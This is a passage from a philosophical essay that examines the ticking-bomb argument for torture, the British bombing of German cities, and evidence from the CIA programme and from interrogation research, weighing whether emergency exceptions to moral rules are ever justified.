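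These results count against treating the case as certain, but they don't prove Luban's claim. A 43 per cent chance of saving a city is not vanishingly slight. Luban's conclusion requires some of the conditions to have probabilities far below 0.8. If six of them have a probability of 0.9 and the other two only 0.2, the chance that they all hold falls to about 2 per cent. The conditions most likely to have such low probabilities are those about whether torture produces the truth quickly, and estimating them requires evidence about interrogation.

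A single figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. McMahan compares two cases in which torture achieves nothing. In one, officers rightly believe that an attack is coming, but the prisoner turns out to have no connection with the terrorists. In the other, they know that the prisoner is a senior terrorist who took part in earlier attacks, but no new attack is coming. McMahan thinks the innocent man is wronged far more gravely. The terrorist may be in no position to complain, because his own activities gave the officers good reason to fear an attack. If McMahan is right, interrogators should need more certainty about who the prisoner is than about whether the bomb exists, even though both doubts lower the figure in the same way.

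### Why Shue stopped granting the exception

In his 1978 essay "Torture", Shue argued mainly against the practice. He held that torture is an assault on a defenceless person, and thought the rules of war protected civilians for a similar reason. But he accepted that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the Paris one. He suggested that "artificial cases make bad ethics" and warned readers not to draw conclusions about ordinary cases from this one.

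By 2006, when he published "Torture in Dreamland", Shue thought he had conceded too much. According to Hall's *Torture & Ticking Bombs* (2023), Shue found two faults in the example. It idealizes by adding convenient features that real cases lack: the police have the right man, torture quickly gets the truth from him, and they never do it again. It also abstracts by leaving out inconvenient features of real cases. Shue's main example is the institution behind the torturer. An untrained interrogator is unlikely to get accurate information in a hurry, so a state that wants torture to work in an emergency must recruit and train torturers beforehand. Its torture then cannot be the isolated act that the example describes.

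Shue's objection is more serious than the complaint that ticking bombs are rare, since a rare event can still happen. He argues that the parts of the story conflict with each other. Torture that is likely to work requires an organisation with a budget and staff, and such an organisation will probably not wait years for one bomb.

There is some evidence against Shue's claim that successful torture requires a bureaucracy. In 1988 German police beat a kidnapper until he revealed where he had imprisoned a child in a wooden box, and they found the child alive. But one success by untrained officers doesn't show that others could expect the same result, and Shue could reply that no government would plan its defence against nuclear terrorism around luck.

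Luban considers four possible meanings of Shue's remark about artificial cases. The one he finds most convincing is that some acts should remain unthinkable, and a cartoonish puzzle makes it easier to think about them. McMahan replies that soldiers or police could really face such a choice and would then need guidance about whether to obey the law, which philosophers could not give if they had refused to discuss the question. Both points seem right, but they suit different settings. Philosophers can examine in a seminar an act that police instructors should teach recruits never to consider.

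### Torture as self-defence

In *Torture – The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz* (2006), Uwe Steinhoff argues that torturing a culpable attacker can be justified in the same way as killing one. This defence does not depend on how many people the bomb would kill. Steinhoff points out that most people would rather endure torture for a limited time than die. He imagines a dictator who orders a prisoner either to kill one of ten innocent people or to torture one of them for two hours. If the prisoner refuses to choose, the dictator will kill all ten. The ten would surely want the prisoner to choose torture. Steinhoff concludes that if we may sometimes kill people, we must sometimes be allowed to torture them.

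Shue objects that the captive is defenceless. Steinhoff answers that an army may shell enemy trenches from beyond the range of the enemy's guns. The laws of war don't forbid this just because the soldiers in the trenches cannot shoot back. But those soldiers still threaten the advancing army, whereas a man in handcuffs seems to threaten nobody.

Steinhoff answers this with an example from the philosopher Phillip Montague. A doctor who wants a heart patient to die swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. Only an operation that will kill the doctor can recover it in time. The doctor has finished his attack, but it is his fault that either he or the patient now has to die. Montague and Steinhoff both think the doctor should be the one to die. Similarly, the terrorist has ensured that either he or his victims will suffer.

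The argument works even when there is only one victim. In the film *Dirty Harry*, a kidnapper has hidden a girl in a place where she will suffocate, and a police officer treads on the kidnapper's wounded leg to make him say where she is. Steinhoff thinks the officer does the right thing. McMahan agrees that there need not be many victims. He imagines a captured terrorist whose subordinates are torturing one innocent person at an unknown location. He thinks it could be permissible to torture the terrorist to learn the location, even if he suffered more than the victim would have.

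McMahan calls this justification liability. A person liable to a harm has lost his right not to suffer it, because he is responsible for a wrongful threat that the harm would avert. A lesser-evil justification, like Walzer's defence of the early bombing of Germany, overrides rights that the victim still has. The huge death toll in the ticking-bomb case makes it look like a lesser-evil argument, which McMahan thinks misleads people about why they would accept the torture.

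Steinhoff replies to the objection that interrogators can never be certain. He argues that bodyguards may shoot a man who aims a gun at a head of state, even though the gun could be a toy, and that courts punish people while knowing that some convictions are mistaken. To address the chance that torture will fail, he imagines someone under fire whose only weapon is a gun that always causes the attacker unbearable pain but stops him in time only once in a million shots. Steinhoff sees no reason why the victim should give up that small chance for the attacker's benefit.

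The example is convincing because the victim can see who is shooting. She doubts only whether her gun will work, and if she fails, the person she harms is the one trying to kill her. Interrogators may have the wrong man, and a one-in-a-million chance of success would be a terrible reason to hurt someone who has attacked nobody. Steinhoff treats the risk of torturing an innocent person separately, saying we must weigh it against the risk to the bomb's victims and that torture is justified "if the odds are high enough". He does not say how high the odds must be, so his argument leaves open how certain an interrogator must be.

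Steinhoff also tries to widen the group of people who are liable to torture. A woman hiding from a murderous mob may throw a grenade that kills its unarmed members too, and he infers that a member of a terrorist group might be liable to torture even if he doesn't know where the bomb is. But torturing him would save nobody, whereas the grenade saves the woman. McMahan thinks nobody can be liable to a harm that serves no defensive purpose. Steinhoff disagrees, because that would mean everyone who fought back and failed had wronged their attacker.

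In a later book, *On the Ethics of Torture* (2013), Steinhoff claimed that the silent captive is still attacking, because an attack lasts until the final moment at which the attacker could have stopped it. Gregory Fried, who opposes torture but admits that the argument moved him, objects in his review that captured officers in an unjust war know about coming offensives, and captured scientists know how the weapons work. By Steinhoff's definition, they all go on attacking for as long as they say nothing. Steinhoff opposes making torture an official practice, partly because he thinks justified cases are extremely rare, but Fried replies that they might be the norm in wartime.

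Steinhoff could restrict the argument to prisoners who know about a particular attack planned for the next few hours. This would exclude most of the scientists but still include many of the officers, since armies at war attack each other every day.

### What an imaginary case can prove

In *A Defense of Torture* (2005), Allhoff uses the ticking bomb to argue that almost all the main moral theories permit torture when every fact is certain. The argument is easiest to make for utilitarianism. People who give priority to rights can say that the torture violates one person's rights but prevents the violation of many others'. People choosing rules for their society would accept the torture because they are much more likely to be victims of a bomb than to plant one.

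Allhoff concedes that Kant's theory forbids torturing the terrorist, since the police would be using him merely as a means. He concludes that Kant's theory is wrong, because he is more confident that torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case than he is in any moral theory. He says he has no further argument to offer anyone who disagrees about the case. An absolutist could say the same in defense of the opposite intuition, so Allhoff's argument will persuade only those who already share his intuition.

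His answer to people who call the example unrealistic is better. He claims that torture is permissible if all the stipulated facts are true, so showing that they are never all true does not refute the claim. Philosophers routinely reject utilitarianism because it seems to let a surgeon kill one healthy patient and give his organs to five others, without asking whether a surgeon has ever had the opportunity. McMahan makes a similar point about method. Real events include distracting details, while a philosopher can invent two cases that differ in only one respect and see whether that difference changes people's judgement.

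But this logic limits defenders of torture as much as critics, because a claim about what is permissible when everything is certain doesn't support torture when something is uncertain. Allhoff accepts this in his Uehiro Centre post, where he says that defenders must either find real situations that match the stipulations or explain how a judgement about the perfect case carries over to imperfect ones. In 2005 he suspected that justified cases would occur in the real world, but said he was not equipped to settle the empirical question.

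Hall thinks that because the philosopher stipulates that torture will work, "torture" in the example is only a placeholder for any immoral but effective act. At most, a reader can learn that leaders should sometimes do something terrible to prevent a disaster. Readers can't use their intuitions about the Paris example to learn whether torture is ever the effective act, because that depends on how interrogation works.

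In *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture* (2012), Allhoff insists that ticking-bomb cases concern single acts, not policies. Christopher Morris, in his review of the book, grants that torture may be permissible when everything is certain, but he doubts that the distinction helps with real interrogations, because interrogators work for governments and follow directives. A head of state who decides how to treat one prisoner usually also sets a precedent for later ones.

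Defenders of the thought experiment don't have to support legalizing torture. McMahan thinks torture can be morally required in rare cases, but he supports an absolute legal ban because nearly everyone who tortures does so unjustly and would exploit any exception. Mayerfeld, in *The Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, mainly wants to show that the example is misleading, and he reports McMahan's view that virtually nothing follows from it in practice. So although they disagree about the example, they would give a government much the same advice.

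### A small chance of an enormous loss

An official who cannot meet Luban's conditions may stop claiming certainty and appeal to the size of the disaster instead. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, made this argument in November 2001 when discussing intelligence about contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a one per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty.

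A one per cent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. People buy fire insurance and engineers strengthen dams for the same reason. But treating a one per cent chance as a certainty overstates the danger a hundredfold, and the government would then respond to a vague rumour in the same way as to a photograph of the bomb.

Even the ordinary calculation leads to strange results when applied to torture. Suppose a nuclear bomb would kill a million people, there is a 1 per cent chance that a suspect knows where it is, and torture has a 10 per cent chance of getting the location from him if he does. Torturing him would save 1,000 lives on average. Now suppose there are a hundred suspects, exactly one of whom knows. The calculation is the same for each of them at the start, so it favours torturing them one after another until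 somebody reveals the location. If nobody does, 99 innocent people will have been tortured.

If expected lives saved can justify torture, even strong evidence of a suspect's innocence would not protect him when the possible disaster is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance that torturing him would prevent a billion deaths gives an expected saving of 1,000 lives. A threshold deontologist who forbids torture unless it saves at least 1,000 people would have to allow it here too, if she applied her threshold to expected deaths. For her threshold to restrain anyone, she must also require the disaster to be reasonably likely.

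The calculation goes wrong because it counts remote disasters on only one side. Torture may also lead to disasters. A false confession could send the bomb squad to the wrong district or help to start a war, and the torture of innocent people could drive others to join the terrorists. Let *p* be the chance that torture prevents a loss *L*, let *c* be the harm that it is sure to do, and let *q* be the chance that it causes some other disaster *M*. On a purely consequentialist view, torture is worthwhile only if:

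*p* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *M*

Someone who follows the one percent doctrine counts even a tiny *p* because *L* is so large, but ignores *q* because it is tiny. Suppose that *L* and *M* are each a million deaths. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *q* is 0.05 per cent, torture saves 500 lives on average, before subtracting the harm it is sure to do. If the percentages are swapped, 500 more people die on average. The decision then depends on a difference of one-twentieth of a percentage point between two guesses, and no intelligence service can estimate probabilities that precisely.

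One side can still outweigh the other when both are weighed in the same way. Sometimes there is good evidence for one danger and none for the other, and sometimes a precaution can do little harm. A one per cent chance of a bomb in an office building is plenty of reason to evacuate it, because the evacuation will probably do nothing worse than waste an afternoon.

The self-defence argument cannot justify the doctrine. It permits hurting a man because he is responsible for the threat, and the size of the explosion is not evidence of his responsibility. If there is a one per cent chance that he planted the bomb, there is a 99 per cent chance that he has done nothing to lose his rights, whether the bomb would destroy a café or a city. An official who still wants to torture him has to rely on the lesser-evil argument and admit that he is probably innocent.

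## Whether breaking the rule works, and whether anything else would

The inequality used against the one percent doctrine took *p* as the chance that torture prevents a disaster. This overstates the case for torture if ordinary questioning might also prevent the disaster. Suppose torture has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the location of a bomb in time, and a skilled interviewer who never touches the prisoner has a 25 per cent chance. Choosing torture then raises the chance of finding the bomb in time by only five percentage points, and only that gain can be weighed against the wrong done to the prisoner. If the interviewer has the better chance, choosing torture leads to more deaths on average.

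An emergency argument therefore needs both premise 4, that breaking the rule would avert the threat, and premise 5, that nothing permissible would. Both are factual claims, because their truth depends on what bombers and interrogators can do.

Taken literally, premise 5 is never true, because there is always one more envoy to send or question to ask. A more usable test of last resort is whether any permissible course had a comparable chance of success, given what the decision-makers knew or could have found out. Under this test, ignorance of the alternatives does not excuse leaders who never looked for any.

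### What British leaders knew about their bombers

In July 1940 Churchill wrote that he could see no way to defeat Hitler without a devastating attack on Germany by heavy bombers. Returning crews reported that they had hit their targets. In the summer of 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had a civil servant named D.M. Butt check these reports against more than 600 photographs taken from the bombers in June and July.

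Butt found that, overall, one attacking aircraft in three got within five miles of its target, but the proportion varied widely with the target and the moonlight. It was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Under a full moon it was two in five, and under a new moon one in fifteen. A circle five miles in radius covers nearly 79 square miles, so many of the bombs dropped inside it must also have missed. Postwar studies found that about half of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

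Senior air force commanders disputed Butt's statistics and commissioned their own study. According to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, its planners calculated in September 1941 that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They had extrapolated from the damage German raids had done to British cities. Churchill was unconvinced and told the head of the air force that the effects of bombing had proved "greatly exaggerated", and that the most one could expect was a "seriously increasing annoyance" to Germany. He wrote this in the middle of the period Walzer calls a supreme emergency, and a serious annoyance is much less than premise 4 requires.

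If the bombers could not find factories, they could still try to break German morale. But War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* points out that nobody quite knew what damaging morale meant or how it would help win the war, and that German raids seemed to have strengthened British morale. In March 1942 Cherwell proposed making about a third of the German population homeless. He cited research on air raids in Hull and Birmingham as evidence that losing a house breaks people's spirit. The scientists who did that research finished their report about a week later, and they had found no panic in either town. The government went ahead even though two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought Cherwell's estimate of the likely destruction was five or six times too high.

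### What the bombing did to Germany

Near the end of the war, Roosevelt ordered a large study of what the bombing had achieved. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) estimated that Britain had put 40 to 50 per cent of its war production into its air forces. It also judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) takes its title from that judgment. But the judgment covers everything aircraft did, including protecting armies and attacking fuel plants.

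The survey's findings about cities were less favourable. In the summer of 1943 British raids destroyed about a third of Hamburg's houses and killed tens of thousands of people, yet within five months the city had regained roughly 80 per cent of its output. German arms production tripled between early 1942 and the middle of 1944. Attacks on fuel plants did much more damage to production, and they could have succeeded without hurting any civilians. Synthetic fuel plants made 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944, just before the main attacks on them began, and 5,000 tons in September.

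For *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed more than 3,000 German civilians. It found that bombing had made people frightened, hopeless and apathetic, but that most had kept working. Many would have voted to leave the war, but they lived in a police state and had no such vote. Morale was not much lower in the most heavily bombed cities than in moderately bombed ones, so the heaviest raids had done little more to reduce it. The smaller British survey concluded that the attack on German towns had failed to break morale and had done little to reduce war production.

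Later historians have disputed parts of this. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze argues that the surveys missed the importance of the British attacks on the Ruhr in 1943. German arms production had been growing by more than 5 per cent a month, and Tooze thinks the raids stopped that growth for the rest of the year by disrupting supplies of steel and components. Richard Overy, in *The Bombing War* (2013), is more sceptical about the direct damage but stresses how many guns and fighter aircraft Germany kept at home to defend its cities. Both give good reasons to think the bombing hurt Germany more than its output figures suggest, since output might have risen even faster without the raids.

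This only weakly supports Walzer's exception, because the damage Tooze describes began in the spring of 1943. By then Bomber Command had four-engined aircraft and much better navigation, and the emergency Walzer describes had been over for months. The raids of 1940 and 1941 did little harm to the German war effort. Britain could have built the aircraft and trained the crews without aiming at city centres, which weakens the possible defence that it had to keep bombing in those years to have an effective force later.

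### What else Britain could have done

Walzer says, correctly, that bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. But Britain also had to avoid defeat, and for that it needed food and oil from across the Atlantic. German submarines were sinking the ships that carried these supplies, and Coastal Command, the part of the air force that protected shipping, had very little to fight the submarines with.

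*Despatch by ACM Sir Frederick W Bowhill on the Air Operations* lists the force Bowhill led at the start of the war. It had ten squadrons of Ansons, which could fly only 255 sea miles out and carried two small bombs each. Only two of its six flying-boat squadrons had modern aircraft. It had two squadrons of an obsolescent torpedo bomber for attacking enemy warships.

Blackett later estimated that in about 30 flights a long-range Liberator could save at least six merchant ships by protecting Atlantic convoys from Iceland, or drop less than 100 tons of bombs on Berlin, destroying some houses and killing at most a couple of dozen people. Britain had very few Liberators before 1943, and its 1940 bombers could not reach the middle of the Atlantic, so his comparison does not settle what Britain should have done in the worst months. But the older bombers could have patrolled nearer home, where many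 submarines were then hunting, laid more mines in German shipping lanes, or attacked the French ports that the submarines used. Butt had shown that crews could usually find those ports.

These alternatives would not have given the British public the satisfaction of hitting back at German cities, and they might not have impressed the United States as much. But as ways of surviving, they compare well with raids that mostly missed. Ministers could still believe their crews' reports in the autumn of 1940, but after reading Butt's findings in August 1941, they had good reason to doubt premise 4 and to look harder at the alternatives.

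### Which claim about torture an emergency argument needs

An emergency argument for torture requires that torture be likely to produce the truth before the bomb goes off, and more likely to do so than the best permissible method. Many opponents say that torture never produces the truth, and many defenders reply that it sometimes does. The defenders are right, as the German kidnapping case of 1988 shows, but an occasional success doesn't establish that torture meets either requirement.

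Opponents who insist that torture never works claim more than they need to, because one good counterexample refutes them. Defenders who find such an example still have to show that the torture worked quickly, that nothing else would have worked and that interrogators could have expected it to succeed.

### The CIA programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 39 of them. Interrogators slammed prisoners into walls, kept them awake for up to 180 hours and subjected three of them to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. Two contract psychologists devised the techniques. They had helped train American airmen to resist interrogation, but neither had conducted a real interrogation. They also used the techniques on prisoners and helped judge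 whether the techniques were working. The CIA paid them and their company more than 80 million dollars.

The CIA had earlier taken a different view of such methods, telling Congress in 1989 that inhumane techniques "will probably result in false answers". Feinstein (2014) reminded the Senate of this in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*. Dianne Feinstein chaired the committee that investigated the programme, and its staff spent years going through more than six million pages of CIA records.

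Senate investigators found that at least 26 of the CIA's 119 prisoners did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. According to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, one was an "intellectually challenged" man whom the agency held only to put pressure on a relative. Luban's second condition for a real ticking-bomb case is that the interrogators have captured the right person. The CIA failed to meet an easier standard, that a prisoner was worth detaining at all, in more than a fifth of cases.

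The CIA justified the techniques by saying they produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) examined 20 of the most prominent successes the agency claimed and rejected all of them. In some cases the prisoners' information had nothing to do with the success. In others the CIA already had the information from another source, or had obtained it from the same prisoner before using the techniques. Some of the plots the agency claimed to have stopped were never feasible. The committee also found that seven of the 39 prisoners subjected to the techniques produced no intelligence, and that several invented threats.

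Feinstein said the committee had not found a single ticking-bomb case. The committee found that torture had not produced useful intelligence that was unavailable by other means. It did not conclude that the prisoners had never provided any intelligence, a claim Feinstein also rejected.

The committee found that interrogators usually began using the techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived. The CIA was therefore not using them as a last resort, and the interrogators could not know what the prisoner would have told a patient interviewer.

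### What the programme's defenders showed

In its formal reply, the CIA (2013) insisted that all 20 cases supported its overall claim that the interrogations had produced unique intelligence. In the search for Osama bin Laden, for example, it said that prisoners' information had helped it to distinguish his courier from many other associates. It stood by everything it had said about 11 of the cases and admitted errors or imprecision in its accounts of the other nine. But the agency took no position on whether it could have learned the same things in another way, which it called "unknowable". It also admitted that it had never thoroughly analysed how effective the techniques were.

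An official who says the alternatives are unknowable cannot consistently claim that there were none. The CIA's reply defends the value of the programme's intelligence, but even if it is correct, it does not support premise 5.

Six Republican senators on the committee wrote a sharper dissent, *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They objected that the committee's staff had interviewed no witnesses, and they challenged the committee's account of 17 of the 20 cases. They also calculated that 82 per cent of the prisoners subjected to the techniques had produced some intelligence, compared with 57.5 per cent of the others, but conceded that these figures did not measure how valuable the intelligence was. The two groups also differed from the start, because the CIA had requested the techniques for prisoners it thought knew about imminent attacks (Miles, 2016, *Perspectives on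 Enhanced Interrogation Techniques*). Such prisoners would probably have produced more intelligence under any kind of questioning.

The senators' best evidence concerns Abu Zubaydah, the first prisoner in the programme. In April 2002 he gave information that identified Jose Padilla, an American whom al-Qaeda had sent to carry out an attack. The committee credited agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who had been building rapport with him. The senators replied that interrogators had kept him awake for 126.5 of the 136 hours before he gave the information. If the senators are right, the case is not clear evidence for either rapport-building or sleep deprivation, because the FBI agents were using both at once.

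The senators also credited information that Abu Zubaydah gave on 20 August 2002, after more than two weeks of almost continuous abuse. They said it led to raids in Karachi on 10 and 11 September, in which Pakistani forces captured Ramzi bin al-Shibh, another senior member of al-Qaeda. Even if they are right about this too, both interrogations took too long to stop a bomb set to explode the same day. In April the interrogators had needed more than five days, and in the summer more than five weeks passed between the start of the abuse and the raids. These cases may show that brutal interrogation can help a long investigation, but that is a different argument from the ticking bomb, and it would justify torturing many more people.

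### What extreme stress does to memory and judgement

An interrogator needs a prisoner who is both willing to tell the truth and able to remember it. Researchers cannot ethically torture volunteers to test their memory, but military training offers a partial substitute. American service members who train for capture go through a harsh mock prison camp, with little food or sleep. Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied more than 500 of them, each of whom had faced one high-stress interrogation, with physical confrontation, and one low-stress interrogation. A day after leaving the camp, they tried to pick out an interrogator from a live line-up. Only 30 per cent correctly identified the high-stress interrogator, though they had spent at least half an hour with him, compared with 62 per cent for the low-stress one.

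This finding applies only loosely to the ticking bomb. The trainees were trying to remember a stranger they had met under stress, whereas a terrorist has to recall an address that he learned calmly and may have thought about for weeks. That memory is probably much more durable. In *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015), the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues that extreme stress also disrupts the recall of older memories. He is probably right that long abuse makes a prisoner less reliable, but the evidence does not show that a terrorist would forget where he had put a bomb.

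Compliance is a bigger problem, because exhausted people agree to things that aren't true. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Steven Frenda and colleagues falsely accused students of pressing a forbidden key on a computer. Half of those who had stayed awake all night signed a confession at the first request, compared with 18 per cent of those who had slept. Confessing had trivial stakes, but the students had missed only one night's sleep and nobody was hurting them.

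Prisoners can also lie. Senator John McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, told the Senate that victims will give misleading information if they think their captors will believe it. When his interrogators demanded the names of the men in his squadron, he gave them the names of the Green Bay Packers football team's offensive line. An interrogator can catch such a lie by checking it, but in an emergency there may be time to check only one answer.

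### The archives of the Inquisition

The political scientist Ron Hassner has offered some of the best evidence that torture can produce accurate information. He studied the archives of the Spanish Inquisition, whose scribes recorded what happened in the torture chamber. According to his summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), tortured and untortured witnesses gave matching accounts of collaborators, places, events and religious practices. Hassner concludes that the information was often reliable, though the inquisitors treated it with suspicion.

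The historian François Soyer (2017) reads the records differently. He describes a circular logic in which the inquisitors knew that torture was flawed but kept using it because it gave them the results they wanted. Matching accounts are better evidence than a single confession, but they can match because the inquisitors asked everyone the same leading questions. The untortured witnesses are also an imperfect check, since they knew what might happen to them if they gave the wrong answer.

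Even if Hassner is right, the system he describes was nothing like a ticking-bomb interrogation. According to Woodslane, which distributes his book *Anatomy of Torture*, the inquisitors used torture to test information they already had, not to uncover startling new evidence. *Does Torture Work?*, a review of the book by Everything Is Horrible, adds that prisoners could wait months or years between sessions while officials questioned other witnesses. This supports Shue's argument that reliable torture needs an institution.

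### Questioning without force

Interviewers who use rapport try to build a working relationship with a suspect. They treat him with respect, ask open questions, listen to the answers and use evidence to test what he tells them. They can still question him hard. Feinstein said these methods had produced good intelligence in the CIA's own cases, especially when interrogators knew enough to recognise a lie.

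Laurence Alison and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings of British police interviews with terrorism suspects. Suspects revealed more to interviewers who were respectful and adaptable, and even a little hostile or domineering behaviour was associated with getting less information. Suspects who were already willing to talk may have been easier to treat well, so part of the effect could run the other way. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners and detainees in several countries about their interviews. Rapport was associated with earlier disclosure, which casts doubt on the assumption that kindness is always slower than coercion. But the study relied on people's memories and did not assign interview methods at random.

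Controlled experiments avoid that problem, though they are less realistic. Mary Catlin and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on true and false confessions. Accusatory questioning, in which the interviewer presses a suspect to admit guilt, produced more false confessions than open questioning aimed at gathering information, but it did not produce more true ones. Most participants were ordinary volunteers accused of minor wrongdoing, and the accusatory methods were much milder than torture.

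No study has compared torture with rapport when a bomb was about to explode, and none ever will. The available evidence favours rapport, and much of it is good. An official who wants to torture someone needs evidence that torture works better, and there is hardly any. Trying rapport first and torture if it fails requires time for both, and a suspect who expects torture to follow has little reason to trust the first interviewer.

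The *Méndez Principles* (2021) turn this research into guidance for police and intelligence services. Specialists in law, psychology and policing drafted them, and they are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations expert on torture who had called for an international standard on interviewing. The principles treat effective interviewing as a professional skill that requires training, legal safeguards and attention to a suspect's vulnerabilities. A government that has not trained its interviewers may therefore lack a good alternative when it claims to be breaking the rule as a last resort, and it would have helped to create the necessity it pleads.

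Norwegian police faced something close to a ticking bomb on 22 July 2011. Anders Breivik had set off a bomb in Oslo and then killed 69 people on the island of Utøya. After his arrest he said other cells were ready to attack. Officers questioned him on the island that night without force, and he talked at length. Investigators later concluded he had acted alone. If the officers had tortured him for accomplices' names, he could have stopped the pain only by inventing some, and the police would have spent the night hunting innocent people.

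## What one exception does to the rule

Someone can think the officers on Utøya should have tortured Breivik and still think Norway should not let its police torture anyone they believe is hiding a second attack. That permission would affect every prisoner on whom officers used it, including the ones they were wrong about, rather than one prisoner on one night. McMahan, for example, accepts torture in rare cases but not a law that permits it.

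Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, argues that the ticking-bomb case hides the difference between a single act of torture and a practice of it. In the story, officials who would never normally torture anyone make one desperate decision. A real state considering whether it may torture is nearly always deciding whether to have a practice of torture. The bombing of German cities was also a practice. Once Britain had a growing bomber force and a commander who believed in the raids, the raids continued beyond the emergency that Walzer thinks justified them.

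If superiors approve when an officer who faces a real bomb breaks the rule, they tell every other officer what they will approve next time. A defender of the single act can reply that the officer is not responsible for what other officers do later, which would be a good reply if he acted alone and his superiors punished him.

### How many uses would be mistakes

Suppose that officials claim an emergency in 1,000 cases, and that in 10 of them there really is a bomb that only torture will find in time. Skilled reviewers recognise 9 of the 10 real emergencies and wrongly accept only 5 per cent of the other 990 claims, or about 50. They therefore approve torture about 59 times, and about 50 of those approvals, or 85 per cent, are mistakes.

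The reviewers reject 95 per cent of false claims and still do badly, because there are 99 false claims for every true one. In general, let *r* be the share of claims that are true, *h* the share of true claims that officials accept, and *f* the share of false claims that they accept. Then:

share of uses that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + *hr*]

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same reviewers would approve 90 real cases and 45 false ones, so only a third of the uses would be mistakes. Stricter reviewers would approve fewer false claims, but they would probably miss more bombs. If they accepted only 1 per cent of false claims and recognised 5 of the original 10 real emergencies, about two-thirds of the uses would still be mistakes.

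Nobody has the real figures, but *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) cites an estimate from one campaign. The political scientist Darius Rejali calculated that in the Battle of Algiers in 1957, the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. That is an error rate of about 94 per cent, even counting every FLN member as a correct choice, whether or not he knew about a bomb. But the French were rounding people up in large numbers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well careful reviewers would do.

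A consequentialist need not reject the policy just because its error rate is high. If each of the nine bombs would have killed 100 people, and torture always worked where nothing else would, the policy would save 900 lives, while about 50 people who could not help would be tortured. If torture raised the chance of finding each bomb by only five percentage points, as in the example of the skilled interviewer, the policy would save 45 lives on average. Threshold deontologists might approve of all nine justified uses and condemn the other 50 or so, but the official who signs the approvals cannot tell which are which.

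Mistakes can also harm people outside the interrogation room. Mayerfeld gives the example of Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom CIA officers or their Egyptian partners tortured until he said that Saddam Hussein had trained al-Qaeda to use weapons of mass destruction. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, relied on this statement when he argued for war with Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003. Al-Libi later retracted it. The American government had other reasons for invading and might have done so anyway, but his statement helped it persuade people.

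### How an exception spreads

The calculation treats the number of claims as fixed, but an exception gives officials a reason to make more claims. If they learn that claiming an emergency gets them permission, and claims double to 2,000 while real emergencies stay at 10, then 92 per cent of the uses of the exception are mistakes. If reviewers also relax and accept 10 per cent of false claims instead of 5, the figure rises to 96 per cent.

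Luban shows how the criteria can loosen through steps that each look reasonable. An official who would torture the man who planted a bomb may next torture a man who might know about a plot that might exist. He may then torture fifty captives at Guantánamo Bay because one of them could know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, and later a suspect's child. Some defenders of torture say that al-Qaeda is the ticking bomb, so torture to get any information that would weaken it meets the criteria. Luban replies that by this reasoning Japan could have tortured captured Americans in the hope of shooting down the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima.

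An official could refuse to take these steps in the argument, but officials in Algeria took them. Michelle Farrell, a lawyer writing for E-International Relations, describes how French officers defended torture as the only way to stop imminent attacks, and how this defense became a justification for using torture against any threat.

An exception also creates jobs for interrogators, doctors and lawyers. Shue warned that people with such jobs are unlikely to wait years for one bomb. Waldron's *Torture and Positive Law* (2004) quotes the legal scholar Seth Kreimer's prediction that trained torturers "will predictably seek outlets for their skills". Lawyers and managers may also want to find emergencies, because a unit that never finds one will have trouble defending its budget.

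In a large organisation, the person who decides that a case is an emergency is rarely the person who hurts the prisoner. Luban borrows an observation from the sociologist Robert Jackall, who studied corporate managers and found that they push details down to subordinates, partly to avoid guilty knowledge. The interrogator hears only that the rules have changed, even if a minister agonised over whether the conditions for torture were met.

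Interrogators' sense of what is normal also changes. During the "Dirty War" of the 1970s and early 1980s, when Argentina's military rulers kidnapped and killed thousands of suspected opponents, many torturers at first had qualms, and priests reassured them. The torturers also had something like a deadline, because guerrilla cells fled once a member had been missing for 48 hours. By the end, according to accounts that Luban cites, young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture. Argentina was a dictatorship, so a democracy might have stopped sooner. Luban also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards soon began to abuse students playing prisoners. That is weak evidence, because Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the organisers had coached the guards.

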